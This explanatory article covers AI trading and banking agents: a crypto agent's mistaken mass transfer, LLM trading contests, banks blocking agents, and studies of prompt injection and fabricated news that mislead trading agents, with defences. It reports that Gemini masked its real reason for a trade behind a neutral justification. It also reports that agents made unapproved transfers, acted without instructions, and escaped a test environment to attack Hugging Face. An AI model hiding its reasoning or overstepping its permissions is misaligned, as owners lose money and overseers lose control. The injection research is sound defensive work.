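Apple's summaries could mislead a reader, but the phone did nothing else with them. A language-model agent can act on what it reads. It is a language model connected to tools, such as a trading account, that it can use repeatedly without a person directing each step. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde read a stranger's post on X asking for about $320 and sent him cryptocurrency worth more than $400,000 on paper.

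Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent with OpenClaw, a framework for running such agents. He gave it $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, an X account, and access to trading programs. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the aim was to turn the money into $1 million, and that Pash told the agent to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet. They also arranged for the wallet to receive a fee whenever anyone traded LOBSTAR.

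The agent's feed included the replies to its posts. When someone begged for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send the tokens to that person and post a mocking comment. Pash did not approve the transfers.

### What the restart erased

Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, explains that OpenClaw agents have three layers of memory:

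- The current conversation, which contains the agent's recent messages and actions. The model receives it with every request.
- Files on disk that describe the agent's personality, tools and long-term notes. OpenClaw loads them at the start of each session.
- A search index, which lets the agent look up its notes by meaning.

When a conversation becomes too long, OpenClaw prompts the model to save anything important to the files, then summarises the older part of the conversation.

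On 22 February Pash found that the agent had done nothing for over six hours. One message in the conversation contained a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every request before it reached the model. Summarising the conversation also required a request to the model, so that failed too, and the step that saves important facts never ran. Pash had to start a new session with an empty conversation.

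The agent's files survived and preserved its personality. Pash told it to read its old conversations, which restored its habit of giving tokens to beggars. But it no longer knew that it already owned about 52 million LOBSTAR, because it had never written this in a file.

A user then replied that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance to see how many tokens to send. It should have calculated

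tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before it

At SolanaFloor's valuation, $300 would have bought roughly 36,000 tokens. The agent checked its balance only after the purchase, assumed it had just bought all 52 million tokens, and sent them all, about 1,400 times the intended amount.

The balance was accurate and up to date, just as the ratio in Moonwell's price feed was correct. Saving the balance to a file before the crash would have helped only if the agent had updated the file after every trade. Checking the balance before and after each purchase requires no memory of earlier sessions. A limit of, say, $1,000 per transfer would also have stopped the mistake, even if the agent was wrong about its tokens.

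Some press reports gave a simpler explanation, that the agent had misplaced a decimal point. An error of three decimal places would be about the right size, but it would be a strange coincidence if it produced exactly the number of tokens in the wallet. Pash's explanation accounts for that match.

His post is unclear about what the agent read. In the technical part, he says it read transcripts of its old session, which should have included its earlier balance checks. In the main story, he says he told it to read their conversations on Telegram, a messaging app. Those might not have mentioned the balance, which would explain why the agent never learned of its holdings.

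Blockchain records can confirm the transfer, but the explanation for it comes mainly from Pash. SolanaFloor notes that traders wondered whether it was a publicity stunt. There was a motive for one, because attention increased trading, which earned the agent more fees. By Pash's account, the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. Still, the error he describes is ordinary, and he admits he was running an old version of OpenClaw in which the fault with long tool names had apparently not yet been fixed. Someone independent could settle whether the transfer was a stunt by examining the session logs.

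### $450,000 on paper, $40,000 in cash

Pash put the loss at about $450,000 and SolanaFloor at $441,000. The agent put it at about a quarter of a million dollars, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). Such figures are the number of tokens multiplied by a recent price, and the price of LOBSTAR was changing quickly. The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000.

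He got so little because he was selling 5% of all LOBSTAR at once, and few people were ready to buy. Many blockchain exchanges trade from a pool that contains both tokens and money. A common rule sets the price so that the number of tokens multiplied by the amount of money stays the same after each trade, ignoring fees. Someone who sells tokens into such a pool receives

proceeds = M × V ÷ (M + V)

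where M is the money in the pool and V is the value of the tokens at the price before the sale. If V is $441,000, proceeds of $40,000 imply a pool with only about $44,000 in it. The real sale may have involved several trades, with new buyers arriving in between, so this is only an illustration. But in any such pool the seller can never receive more than M, however valuable the tokens look on paper.

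The agent might have made more than $40,000 by selling slowly, but $450,000 was not a realistic price for the whole holding. The agent had also received nearly all the tokens for free. The publicity then raised the price of LOBSTAR, and the tokens the agent had given away were soon worth almost $550,000 on paper.

### Six models with $10,000 each

The startup Nof1 avoided Lobstar Wilde's balance problem in its trading contest, Alpha Arena, by including a current list of each model's account holdings in every request to it. The first season ended on 3 November 2025, after a little over two weeks.

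Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a season in which six models each traded contracts on six cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money and no human intervention. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, trading volumes and statistics calculated from them. It could bet on a rise or a fall, keep its position or close it, and it had to give a reason, a confidence score and a plan for when to sell. The models received no news, so this season could not test how they would respond to a false report. Researchers have studied that in separate experiments.

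The contracts let the models use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money in the account. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought contracts on 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000, with about $10,300 in its account. It kept the position through 443 consecutive decisions over almost 16 hours, until the price reached Claude's target of $111,000. Bitcoin had risen by less than 3%, but the profit before fees was about $1,840, or 18% of the account. If the price had fallen by about 1.5%, an automatic order to limit losses would have closed the position, costing Claude about $1,030, or 10% of the account.

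ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances. The habits in the table come from Nof1, which observed them in trial runs and early in the season.

| Model | Final balance | Change | Trading habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% | Made the largest bets and reported the highest confidence |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% | Set its targets and loss limits far from the purchase price |
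| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% | Rarely bet on a fall |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% | Traded most often |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% | Usually traded least often |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% | Reported the lowest confidence |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that GPT-5 lost 63% of its money. Together, the six models lost about 30%.

Some of the models' mistakes in the trials had nothing to do with predicting prices. Nof1 at first listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite order, even though the instructions explained the order, so a rising price would have looked like a falling one. Models also behaved inconsistently when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. A smaller Qwen model set a target 0.5% above its purchase price, got the arithmetic wrong, noticed the inconsistency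 and then failed to take its profit.

In another trial, Nof1 let a model hold a position unchanged for at most three decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal reasoning contained complaints about this limit. The model then produced a new trading plan with a neutral justification and resumed holding the position. A log containing only the stated justification would not have shown why the model did this.

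In the early trials, the models also lost a lot of money to fees because they traded too often for tiny gains. In response, Nof1 changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades, and introduced leverage. The final results therefore partly reflect Nof1's choices. Nof1 also found that even trivial changes to the prompt could alter the models' behaviour.

### Luck and skill in short contests

Claude's account was up 23% on 20 October, two weeks before the contest ended, and finished down 42%. If the contest had ended on that earlier date, Claude would have looked skilled. Qwen's win is also weak evidence of skill, because large leveraged bets produce large gains when they happen to go the right way. If a coin toss had decided whether each model made or lost money, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of four or more of the six losing money. The six results also weren't independent,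 because all the models traded the same six cryptocurrencies over the same period.

Nof1 warned against naming a best trading model from one season. It held another round, Season 1.5, in late 2025, with US technology shares instead of cryptocurrencies. Eight models competed in four contests, starting each with $10,000. One contest, New Baseline, included news, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025).

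The models again lost about a third of the money. ThinkAdvisor (2026), which republished a Bloomberg article, reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable. The winner, Grok 4.20, had four of those six and gained 12% on average. The other seven models made a profit in only two of their 28 results.

Grok's profits in all four contests are more impressive than a single win, but the contests ran during the same two weeks, so a model that favoured the right shares could have profited in every one. In the contest where Grok did best, it made 158 trades, while Qwen, the winner of the first season, made 1,418. Trading less may have helped Grok by reducing its fees. But in the first season, Gemini, the most active trader, and Grok 4, usually the least active, both lost about half their money or more.

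Longer tests would help, but researchers have to wait for new prices, because a language model tested on old ones may have learned from its training data what happened next. The Flat Circle blog followed 11 trading contests and found that each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. The newsletter magis, in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, calls the results so far "indistinguishable from random". It adds that many of these projects were very simple, so they may be poor evidence of what a professional firm could do with the same models.

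The models in both seasons also date from 2025. Doug Clinton, whose firm runs a fund driven by language models, told Bloomberg that each new release tends to do better at predicting company earnings. Nof1 planned to let models search the web and use more data in its second season. But its founder, Jay Azhang, who sells tools for building trading agents, said language models "can't really make money by themselves".

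### Brokers open accounts to agents

Brokers began offering agent trading to ordinary customers anyway. On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood let customers connect their own agents, which at first could trade only shares. Robinhood had about 27 million funded customers, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026).

Robinhood (2026) requires a separate account for the agent, and the agent can use only the money the customer puts there. The customer gets a notification after each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood says agents will show customers an order before placing it "when appropriate", but it also discloses that an agent may trade without the customer's input on each transaction. For credit card purchases, the customer sets a spending limit and can choose to approve every payment.

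A separate account limits how much an agent can lose. Lobstar Wilde had its own wallet too, but strangers added tokens worth far more on paper than the $50,000 Pash had chosen to risk. Strangers are unlikely to add money to a brokerage customer's account, but the agent can also lose any profits left there. Notifications protect the customer less, since a fast agent could make several bad trades before the customer looks at the phone.

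Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. But the customer assumes all the risk of the agent's orders, and Robinhood says it does not supervise or audit the agents. Finder reviewed the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. SIPC, the US scheme that protects brokerage accounts, covers up to $500,000 per customer if a broker fails and assets are missing, but it does not cover losses from an agent's bad trades.

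### Agents in bank accounts

Some customers gave agents access to their bank accounts without asking the bank. On 22 October 2026 Axios reported that large US banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts. Many of these customers had given an agent their username and password, which usually breaks the bank's rules. Others connected Meta's personal assistant Muse to their accounts through Plaid, a service that shares financial data with apps, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

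Axios also made a more serious claim, that some agents had acted without instructions. One had reportedly phoned a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. Madison Mills, who reported the story for Axios, told CBS News that the agents were mostly following their users' instructions and were not hacking or emptying accounts (CBS News, *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). Reuters' sources confirmed that banks were blocking agents, but only Axios reported that agents had acted without instructions, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes.

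The known number of attempts is small. Charles Schwab's chief executive said his firm blocked "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Neither Axios nor Reuters described a confirmed case of a customer losing money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

Investors may have taken the story more seriously than this evidence justified. Protos reports that five large banks lost a combined $22.8 billion in market value within hours. It also reports that American Banker, a trade publication, corrected a story that wrongly said Morgan Stanley had suffered a breach. Morgan Stanley's shares closed down 1.6% despite its denial. Other news could have contributed to these falls.

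Banks struggle to tell whether an agent is following instructions. A correct password doesn't show whether a person or an agent entered it, or whether the customer wants the transfer. The Associated Press's Twitter account posed a similar problem in 2013, when hackers used the genuine account to publish a false report. Citi lets approved services read account information but does not let outside agents log in or make transactions. This prevents an agent from moving money by mistake, but also from doing useful tasks such as paying a bill.

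Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Agents could move that money to accounts that do. Paying 3% on it would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined profits. The security concerns may still be valid, but this financial motive is a reason to want evidence of actual harm before accepting a complete ban.

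It is also unclear who must pay when an agent makes an unwanted transfer. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, from the technology site Engadget, argues that US law would probably not entitle customers to a refund if they had handed over their passwords, but this is the site's reading of the law, not a court ruling. In October, Bank of America was still working out who should be liable, and said a person should approve money leaving an account. By December, Wells Fargo and Citi had told customers that they were responsible for mistakes by agents they let into their accounts, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026).

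Banks were also restricting their own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters reported in November that several US banks had since set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. No bank had been affected by such an incident, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. Banks were limiting how long their agents could work and which systems they could reach, and preparing to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down. They were also keeping activity records where the agents could not alter them, so that investigators could establish what an agent had done and whether a person had approved it.

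## Experiments that give trading agents false news

Nof1's first trading contest did not include news, but other researchers have given trading agents invented stories in simulations. They distinguish between two kinds of planted text. In prompt injection, the text contains new instructions for the agent, such as an order to sell its shares in Harlow Pumps. In information injection, the text contains only a false claim, such as that Harlow's main factory has burned down. The hacked Associated Press post of 2013 was an example of information injection.

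An agent may resist a stranger's order because it conflicts with the goal its owner has given it, yet accept a false report that a factory has burned down. The report doesn't conflict with that goal, since selling might be the right decision if the report were true, and an agent with a single news feed cannot check whether it is.

### Planted instructions and fabricated news

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) compared the two directly. They built a small agent, about 130 lines of code, that made a single request to GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. For each of 15 US stocks, the request contained prices, technical indicators calculated from them, the account's holdings and cash, and news. The agent replied with "buy", "sell" or "hold" and a number of shares.

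The researchers first recorded the agent's decision on ordinary news, then added a planted text and asked again. They counted an attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. The whole study covers about 10,000 decisions, 6,750 of them in the main comparison:

| Planted text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
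| Several supposed sources that agree | 61.6% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claim about investors' mood | 50.7% |
| All fabricated information | 61.7% |
| All planted instructions | 13.8% |

Random variation does not explain these changes, because 150 repeated requests without a planted text never produced a different decision. However, the gap between instructions and one-sided selections is slightly overstated, because a quarter of the planted instructions concerned tools that the agent did not have. Excluding them raises the figure for instructions to 16.2%. The two categories also overlap, since the one-sided selections included an instruction to consider nothing else.

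Two of the false reports changed the decision for all 15 stocks in every run. This result is less certain than the number of runs suggests, because Wang and Saxena ran each text ten times per stock with very little randomness, and all the main tests used the same trading day. They therefore treat the 15 stocks as the sample. On that basis, the true success rate of these two reports could plausibly be as low as 78%.

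Wang and Saxena explain the results by saying that the agent's instructions tell it to act on news like the fabricated stories. The instructions they print do not quite fit this explanation, because they tell the agent to follow the share price trend and mention news at most as support for a trade. The agent seems to have given dramatic news more weight than its instructions called for.

Other studies found much lower rates. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested a system in which language models acting as analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager passed their conclusions along. It traded Bitcoin and four large US stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. When a tenth of the news articles were fabricated, the attack succeeded on 19–22% of the days on which it could have. Instructions planted in a tenth of the social media posts succeeded on 24–30% of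 such days. The difference was not statistically significant.

Na and colleagues counted a changed decision only if it was the one the attacker wanted, which is stricter than counting any change, but this explains only part of the difference. In a second test by Wang and Saxena, with 22 invented events, the decision changed in 543 of 990 runs. It changed in the intended direction in 474 runs, or 48% of the total. The larger model, the additional roles and the greater number of days may account for the rest of the difference.

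*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also counted any changed decision, but its most effective method changed only 26.67% of decisions about Bitcoin, even though 69% of the information the agent retrieved was false. The definition therefore does not explain why this rate is lower than the 62%. The false texts in *AutoRedTrader* were subtle alterations of financial news, whereas the most effective ones in Wang and Saxena's study reported dramatic events. The 62% describes one agent and one set of texts, so it is a poor estimate for trading agents in general.

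Planted instructions are weak when they arrive through the feed but can be effective when they bypass it. When Na and colleagues placed instructions directly in the input of the risk manager, which made the final decision, the attack succeeded on more than 95% of the days. An attacker would need access to the system itself to do this, whereas anyone can publish a false report.

### Cues of credibility

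Wang and Saxena also rewrote some of the false reports while keeping the central claim. One report, about the arrest of a chief executive, changed the trading decision every time, but never did so when they removed its source or the wording that made it sound urgent. Adding words such as "unconfirmed" reduced the reports' success by 60–80%, while their length made little difference.

The fall from 100% to 0% comes from one claim about one stock, with five runs of each version, and it may not apply to other tasks. Wang and Saxena cite a study of language models that make forecasts, in which the publisher named in a false article made no difference.

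Giving weight to a named source is reasonable, because a report that names investigators is easier to check than an anonymous rumour, and false reports may be rarer when anyone can check them. But this agent could not check the report, because it had no way to find out whether the named source had said anything.

The agent checked which company a report concerned. When the researchers gave it a false report that named a different company, its decision changed only 7% of the time. Most of those cases involved related businesses, such as other technology companies and the chipmaker Nvidia.

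A single false report changed every decision about three stocks, even when it appeared among up to 240 other headlines. Those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false report. A test that included a denial would be more realistic, since in 2013 the White House and the Associated Press (AP) denied the false post from the AP's hacked account within minutes.

### What the agent was about to do

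The effect of a false report depended strongly on the agent's original decision. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions to do nothing but only 12% of decisions to buy. Wang and Saxena point out that the real indicators already supported the decisions to buy. Another, simpler reason is that the invented indicators were written to encourage buying, so an agent that already planned to buy had little to change. False reports of specific events changed every planned purchase and 69% of the decisions to do nothing. The most effective of these reports were bad news.

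No attack succeeded when the agent already owned shares, but Wang and Saxena acknowledge that this result does not show robustness. The agent had decided to sell those shares before it read any false news, and bad news only gave it another reason to sell.

The owner's instructions also affected how often attacks succeeded. On five stocks, attacks changed 70% of decisions when the instructions encouraged frequent trading and 28% when they required high confidence. Under the cautious instructions, attacks changed no decisions on the three stocks the agent would have left alone, but they still changed 70% of decisions on the two it had planned to buy.

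### Larger models

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the attacks on five stocks with larger OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini changed 65% of its decisions, GPT-4o changed 44%, and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, changed 45%.

GPT-4o ignored the invented indicators and the supposed agreement between sources. Both conflicted with the real market data in the same request, so a careful reader could have noticed the problem. The false reports of events conflicted with nothing in the request, and they changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions. They changed 43% of GPT-5's decisions, while the invented indicators changed 60%. The study used only one or two texts of each kind, so the differences between kinds are rough estimates. GPT-5 was more than a year old when the study appeared, and newer models may respond differently.

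The presentation of the planted text could matter more than the choice of model. In most of the study, the text had an explicit label marking it as adversarial. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the text had this label, but it changed 46% of its decisions when the same texts appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed. Three other models changed between 60% and 72% of their decisions when the texts appeared as headlines. These rates come from three stocks and from texts that had already worked well on GPT-4o-mini, so they are probably higher than randomly chosen texts would give.

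### Agents that check one another

A trading system can divide the work among several agents, and one of them might notice a falsehood that another missed. Wang and Saxena compared four arrangements on eight stocks, using one text of each kind:

| Arrangement | How it reaches a decision | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent reads everything and decides | 75% |
| Line | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to a trader | 28% |
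| Star | Three analysts report to an aggregator, which reports to a trader | 9% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views twice, and a trader reads the whole debate | 74% |

In every run of all three team arrangements, including the star, the false claim appeared in the output of at least one agent upstream of the trader. In the star arrangement, the trader received a cautious summary and usually did nothing. In the debate, the analysts tended to converge on the claim, and the trader treated their agreement as confirmation. CNBC's false banner gained credibility in a similar way in 2025, when Reuters repeated it.

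A low success rate does not show that the star arrangement can tell true news from false. A trader that never acted on urgent news would do even better on this test, but it would also keep its shares through a real bankruptcy. Wang and Saxena checked that the star arrangement traded as often as the single agent on ordinary news. However, the star arrangement and the single agent each traded only one of the eight stocks, and the study does not include true reports of equally dramatic events.

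Na and colleagues tested a similar central arrangement, in which three analysts report to one decision-maker. With GPT-4.1, fabricated news meant to make the system sell succeeded on 6% of days, and fabricated news meant to make it buy succeeded on 24%. With a Qwen model, the figures were 17% and 67%. When the GPT-4.1 analysts decided by majority vote instead, false bad news almost never succeeded, but false good news succeeded on 44% of days. On about as many days, at least one of the other two analysts already favoured buying, so one misled analyst was enough to create a majority.

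Opposing views can help if the system keeps them separate. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated trading in Apple shares during November 2021, with false posts in the agents' social media feed. In one team, one agent looked only for reasons to buy, another looked only for reasons to sell, and a third combined their reports. When three-quarters of the posts the agents read were false and negative, this team's return fell by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for an ordinary team and 5.4 for a single agent. Unlike the analysts in Wang and Saxena's debate, the agent looking for reasons to buy could not simply adopt the others' view.

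In the same study, false posts that were randomly positive or negative did no clear harm, even when they made up most of the feed. The consistent direction of false posts did more damage than their number. However, this result comes from one stock in one month. Sua and colleagues also note that constant pessimism can be accurate during a long market decline.

### From a changed decision to a loss

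Changing an agent's decision does not necessarily cost its owner money. In Wang and Saxena's main tests, the agent owned no shares, and its instructions described selling only as a way to close a position. Wang and Saxena still counted a change from "hold" to "sell" as a successful attack, although the agent had nothing to sell under those instructions.

To measure the difference in money, Na and colleagues replaced a single day's decision with the one the attack had produced and calculated the final value of a $100,000 account. For fabricated news, the median successful attack changed the value by $0, and the average attempt added $4. A long series of attacks did more damage. The system with majority voting beat holding the same assets by 12.3 percentage points without false news, but by only 0.3 points when fabricated articles pushed it to buy.

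Wang and Saxena also simulated two months of continuous false news about six stocks, in accounts with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 borrowed. False good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average, because it made the agent buy shares that then mostly rose. More than half of the total gain came from Micron. False bad news cost $309 on average. Even the owners who gained had taken a risk they had not chosen, as the deepest fall in their accounts' value grew by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

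Returns can also look healthy while an agent acts on false news. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, replayed one October of trading in about 100 large US stocks. They gave $5,000 each to an adaptive agent, which chose its own tools and steps, and a procedural agent, which always analysed, decided and traded in a fixed order. Besides the return, they reported the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk:

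Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) ÷ standard deviation of returns

A higher ratio means that the agent earned more for each unit of fluctuation in its account.

| Agent and news | Return | Sharpe ratio | Average share of money invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no added news | 7.81% | 5.72 | 75% |
| Adaptive, real news | 11.59% | 4.34 | 84% |
| Adaptive, fabricated news | 5.26% | 3.20 | 69% |
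| Procedural, fabricated news | 5.83% | 6.76 | 27% |

Fabricated news reduced the adaptive agent's profit from about $580 to $263. Real news had increased its return but lowered its Sharpe ratio, because the agent made larger bets and its account value fluctuated more than twice as much.

Yan and colleagues call the procedural agent's 5.83% return "close to the clean baseline", but they report no run of this agent with real news in the same test. In two other tests, it returned only 0.91% and 0.99% without an attack. If those runs are comparable, the agent earned about six times as much with fabricated news, which would be luck and wouldn't show that it recognised the news as false.

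The agent's large cash balance and small holdings can explain why its account stayed steady. It kept nearly three-quarters of its money in cash, and its largest holding averaged 13% of the account. If a false story made the share price of a holding that size fall by 10%, the account would lose only 1.3%. Yan and colleagues likewise attribute the stability to the agent's fixed structure and say that manipulated stories still influenced its decisions. Testing whether the agent recognizes false stories would require comparing its decisions about the same companies after true and false stories.

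All these simulations replay recorded prices, which do not respond to the false news or to the agent's orders, so they could understate or overstate the agent's losses. In a real market, other traders might react first, and the agent might sell near the bottom, just before a denial restores the price. But an agent that trades once a day might receive the denial before it places an order. The simulations also leave out brokers' controls, such as requiring the customer to approve each trade.

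A limit on the size of orders could prevent much of the damage. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, one piece of false good news led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000. They warn that many agents reading the same post could trade together. A thousand such accounts would place $16 million of orders, which is little for Apple's stock but could be a lot for a small company's. The study does not model the effect on prices, and nobody has published a count of the agents that share a feed.

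### What a filter would block

The obvious defence is to remove false reports before the agent reads them. Wang and Saxena argue that a filter that looks only at the text of each report will struggle, because real breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent. A stricter filter therefore also blocks more true reports. They consider a filter useful if it halves the success of attacks while blocking at most 5% of real news, but would reject one that had to block 20% to match the star arrangement.

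Even 5% can be a high price, because true reports greatly outnumber false ones in most feeds. The number of true alerts blocked for each fake one stopped is

(1 − s) × b ÷ (s × d)

where s is the share of alerts that are fake, b is the share of true alerts that the filter blocks, and d is the share of fakes that it stops. None of these studies measures s in a real news feed, so suppose it is 1%. Of 10,000 urgent alerts, 100 are fake and 9,900 are true. A filter that stops half the fakes and blocks 5% of the true alerts stops 50 fakes and blocks 495 true alerts, or about ten for each fake.

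To match the star arrangement, a filter would have to stop about 85% of the fakes. If it blocked 20% of the true alerts, it would stop 85 fakes and block 1,980 true alerts, or about 23 for each fake. The result depends heavily on the assumed share:

| Share of alerts that are fake | True alerts blocked per fake: first filter | True alerts blocked per fake: stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 235 |
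| 1% | 9.9 | 23 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.1 |

When 1% of alerts are fake, the first filter is worth using only if acting on a fake alert costs at least ten times as much as missing a true one. That might be the case for an agent that can put 80% of its money into one trade, but probably not for one that can risk only a small amount on each report.

Wang and Saxena suggest requiring stronger evidence for larger trades instead of blocking reports altogether. An agent might be allowed to trade $1,000 on an unconfirmed report about Harlow Pumps, and the rest only after Harlow publishes a statement or an independent source confirms the story. A false report could then misdirect $1,000 instead of $16,000. But if the report was true, the owner would gain less, because most of the price change might be over by the time the confirmation arrived.

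## Autonomous programs in fiction compared with the record

Wang and Saxena suggest a small trade first and a larger one after confirmation, but this approach works only for actions that can vary in size. In *Daemon*, a thriller self-published in 2006 by the software consultant Daniel Suarez, a program's entire plan depends on one news report. Matthew Sobol, a game designer with terminal brain cancer, leaves behind software that scans the internet for his obituary. When the obituary appears, the software kills two programmers who had unknowingly helped to build it. It then recruits followers through Sobol's games and takes control of thousands of companies by threatening to wipe their data. A sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), follows the society that the recruits build.

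Suarez told Publishers Weekly (2008) that the technology in the book was real. The plot needs six abilities, and the evidence for them varies a great deal:

| What the plot needs | Closest documented example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a particular event in the news | News-trading programs | Routine, with errors |
| Staying operational while websites and accounts change | Trading agents that ran for about two weeks | Shown only briefly |
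| Interpreting events nobody planned for | Language models that summarise news or trade on it | Routine for summaries, brief for actions |
| Obtaining money | Bots that liquidate loans | Routine for one narrow task |
| Directing people | An AI agent that manages a shop | Shown only briefly |
| Surviving a government's attempts to remove it | None | No known example |

The Daemon is less intelligent than it appears. Frank Rieger's interview with Suarez, reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Daemon*, describes it as a logic tree, a large set of prepared if-then rules. The program gives a follower a task, offers a reward or makes a threat, and scans news feeds to check whether the follower has finished. Suarez says it never understands the events it monitors and relies on its followers to see and hear for it. A modern language model can process a report that its developers did not foresee, and researchers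 have trained models to behave differently when they read headlines from after their training. But a model can also turn an accurate headline into a false one, as Apple's summaries showed.

Rieger objected that the Daemon was "implausibly accurate". Suarez agreed that a real one would make errors. He had written scenes in which the Daemon failed or left a follower stuck in a hopeless loop, but cut them because they distracted from the story. The novel is therefore biased in the opposite direction from incident reports, which leave out most successes.

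One of the Daemon's harder tasks would be to run for years without its creator. Lobstar Wilde needed Pash to restart it after a single fault. A dead person's accounts can also disappear, since Google may delete an account after two years without activity (*About Inactive Account Manager*). Attackers look for unmonitored accounts, and *Google Protects Your Accounts* (Heft-Luthy, 2021) cites a consultant's finding that the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline came through an inactive account. Lending programs on a blockchain last longer because the network keeps running them, but people had to vote before Moonwell's price feed could change.

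Suarez's solution is to give the Daemon many copies of each component and, later, millions of followers who add their own tasks and rules. This is more plausible than software that maintains itself, but by then the Daemon is more like a large organisation than an unattended program.

The Daemon also starts with a lot of money. In a passage Kevin Carson quotes in his review, an investigator finds that tens of millions of dollars left Sobol's accounts right after his death, along with money he had borrowed in his last months. Real agents have also started with their owners' money, but most of the models in Nof1's contests lost part of it. Bots that liquidate loans can make money, but their owners build and maintain them for that one purpose. Ransomware gangs threaten companies much as the Daemon does, but people usually run the operation.

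The Daemon's many copies are realistic, since computer worms have long survived by copying themselves to more machines than anyone can clean. Its ability to keep planning while the US government hunts it is unrealistic. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, compares the summer's attack on Hugging Face to a science fiction film, but breaking into a company's computers is different from surviving for years while people try to remove the program.

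### Software that hires people

Suarez's best prediction was that software would recruit strangers and give them work. The idea came partly from his job designing databases for companies. In Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, he recalls noticing that an algorithm he was working on was directing the work of a thousand people. He drafted both novels as one book between 2002 and early 2004. In 2005, Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where programs can pay people for small tasks.

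RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is closer to the novel because it invites AI agents to hire people for tasks in the physical world. By the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people have signed up (JURIST, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, 2026), but there seems to be far less work than this suggests. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 publicly visible tasks on 20 February, which had attracted 50,953 applications. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 listed no workers, so the people or programs that posted them may simply have closed them.

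It is also unclear how many of the employers were AI agents. Of the 303 tasks, 99 came through software channels, but a person can post through those channels too, and an agent can use the ordinary website. The platform's label does not help, because it described the poster as human in 300 cases, including all 99 from the software channels. A worker therefore could not tell who or what had posted a task. Similarly, Sobol's programmers did not know what their code was for.

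A *WIRED* reporter, Reece Rogers, offered his services on RentAHuman for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. RentAHuman's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, which the company wrote itself, mentions more substantial uses, such as an AI-managed laundromat.

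Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, provides better evidence. Its owners gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, including too many candles, according to the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

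Luna chose its two full-time workers, but Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST notes that the agents on RentAHuman also usually work for a company or developer. The Daemon has no living owner to sign contracts or take responsibility for them, so it controls companies that can employ people and rent buildings in their own names, and no real agent has done anything comparable.

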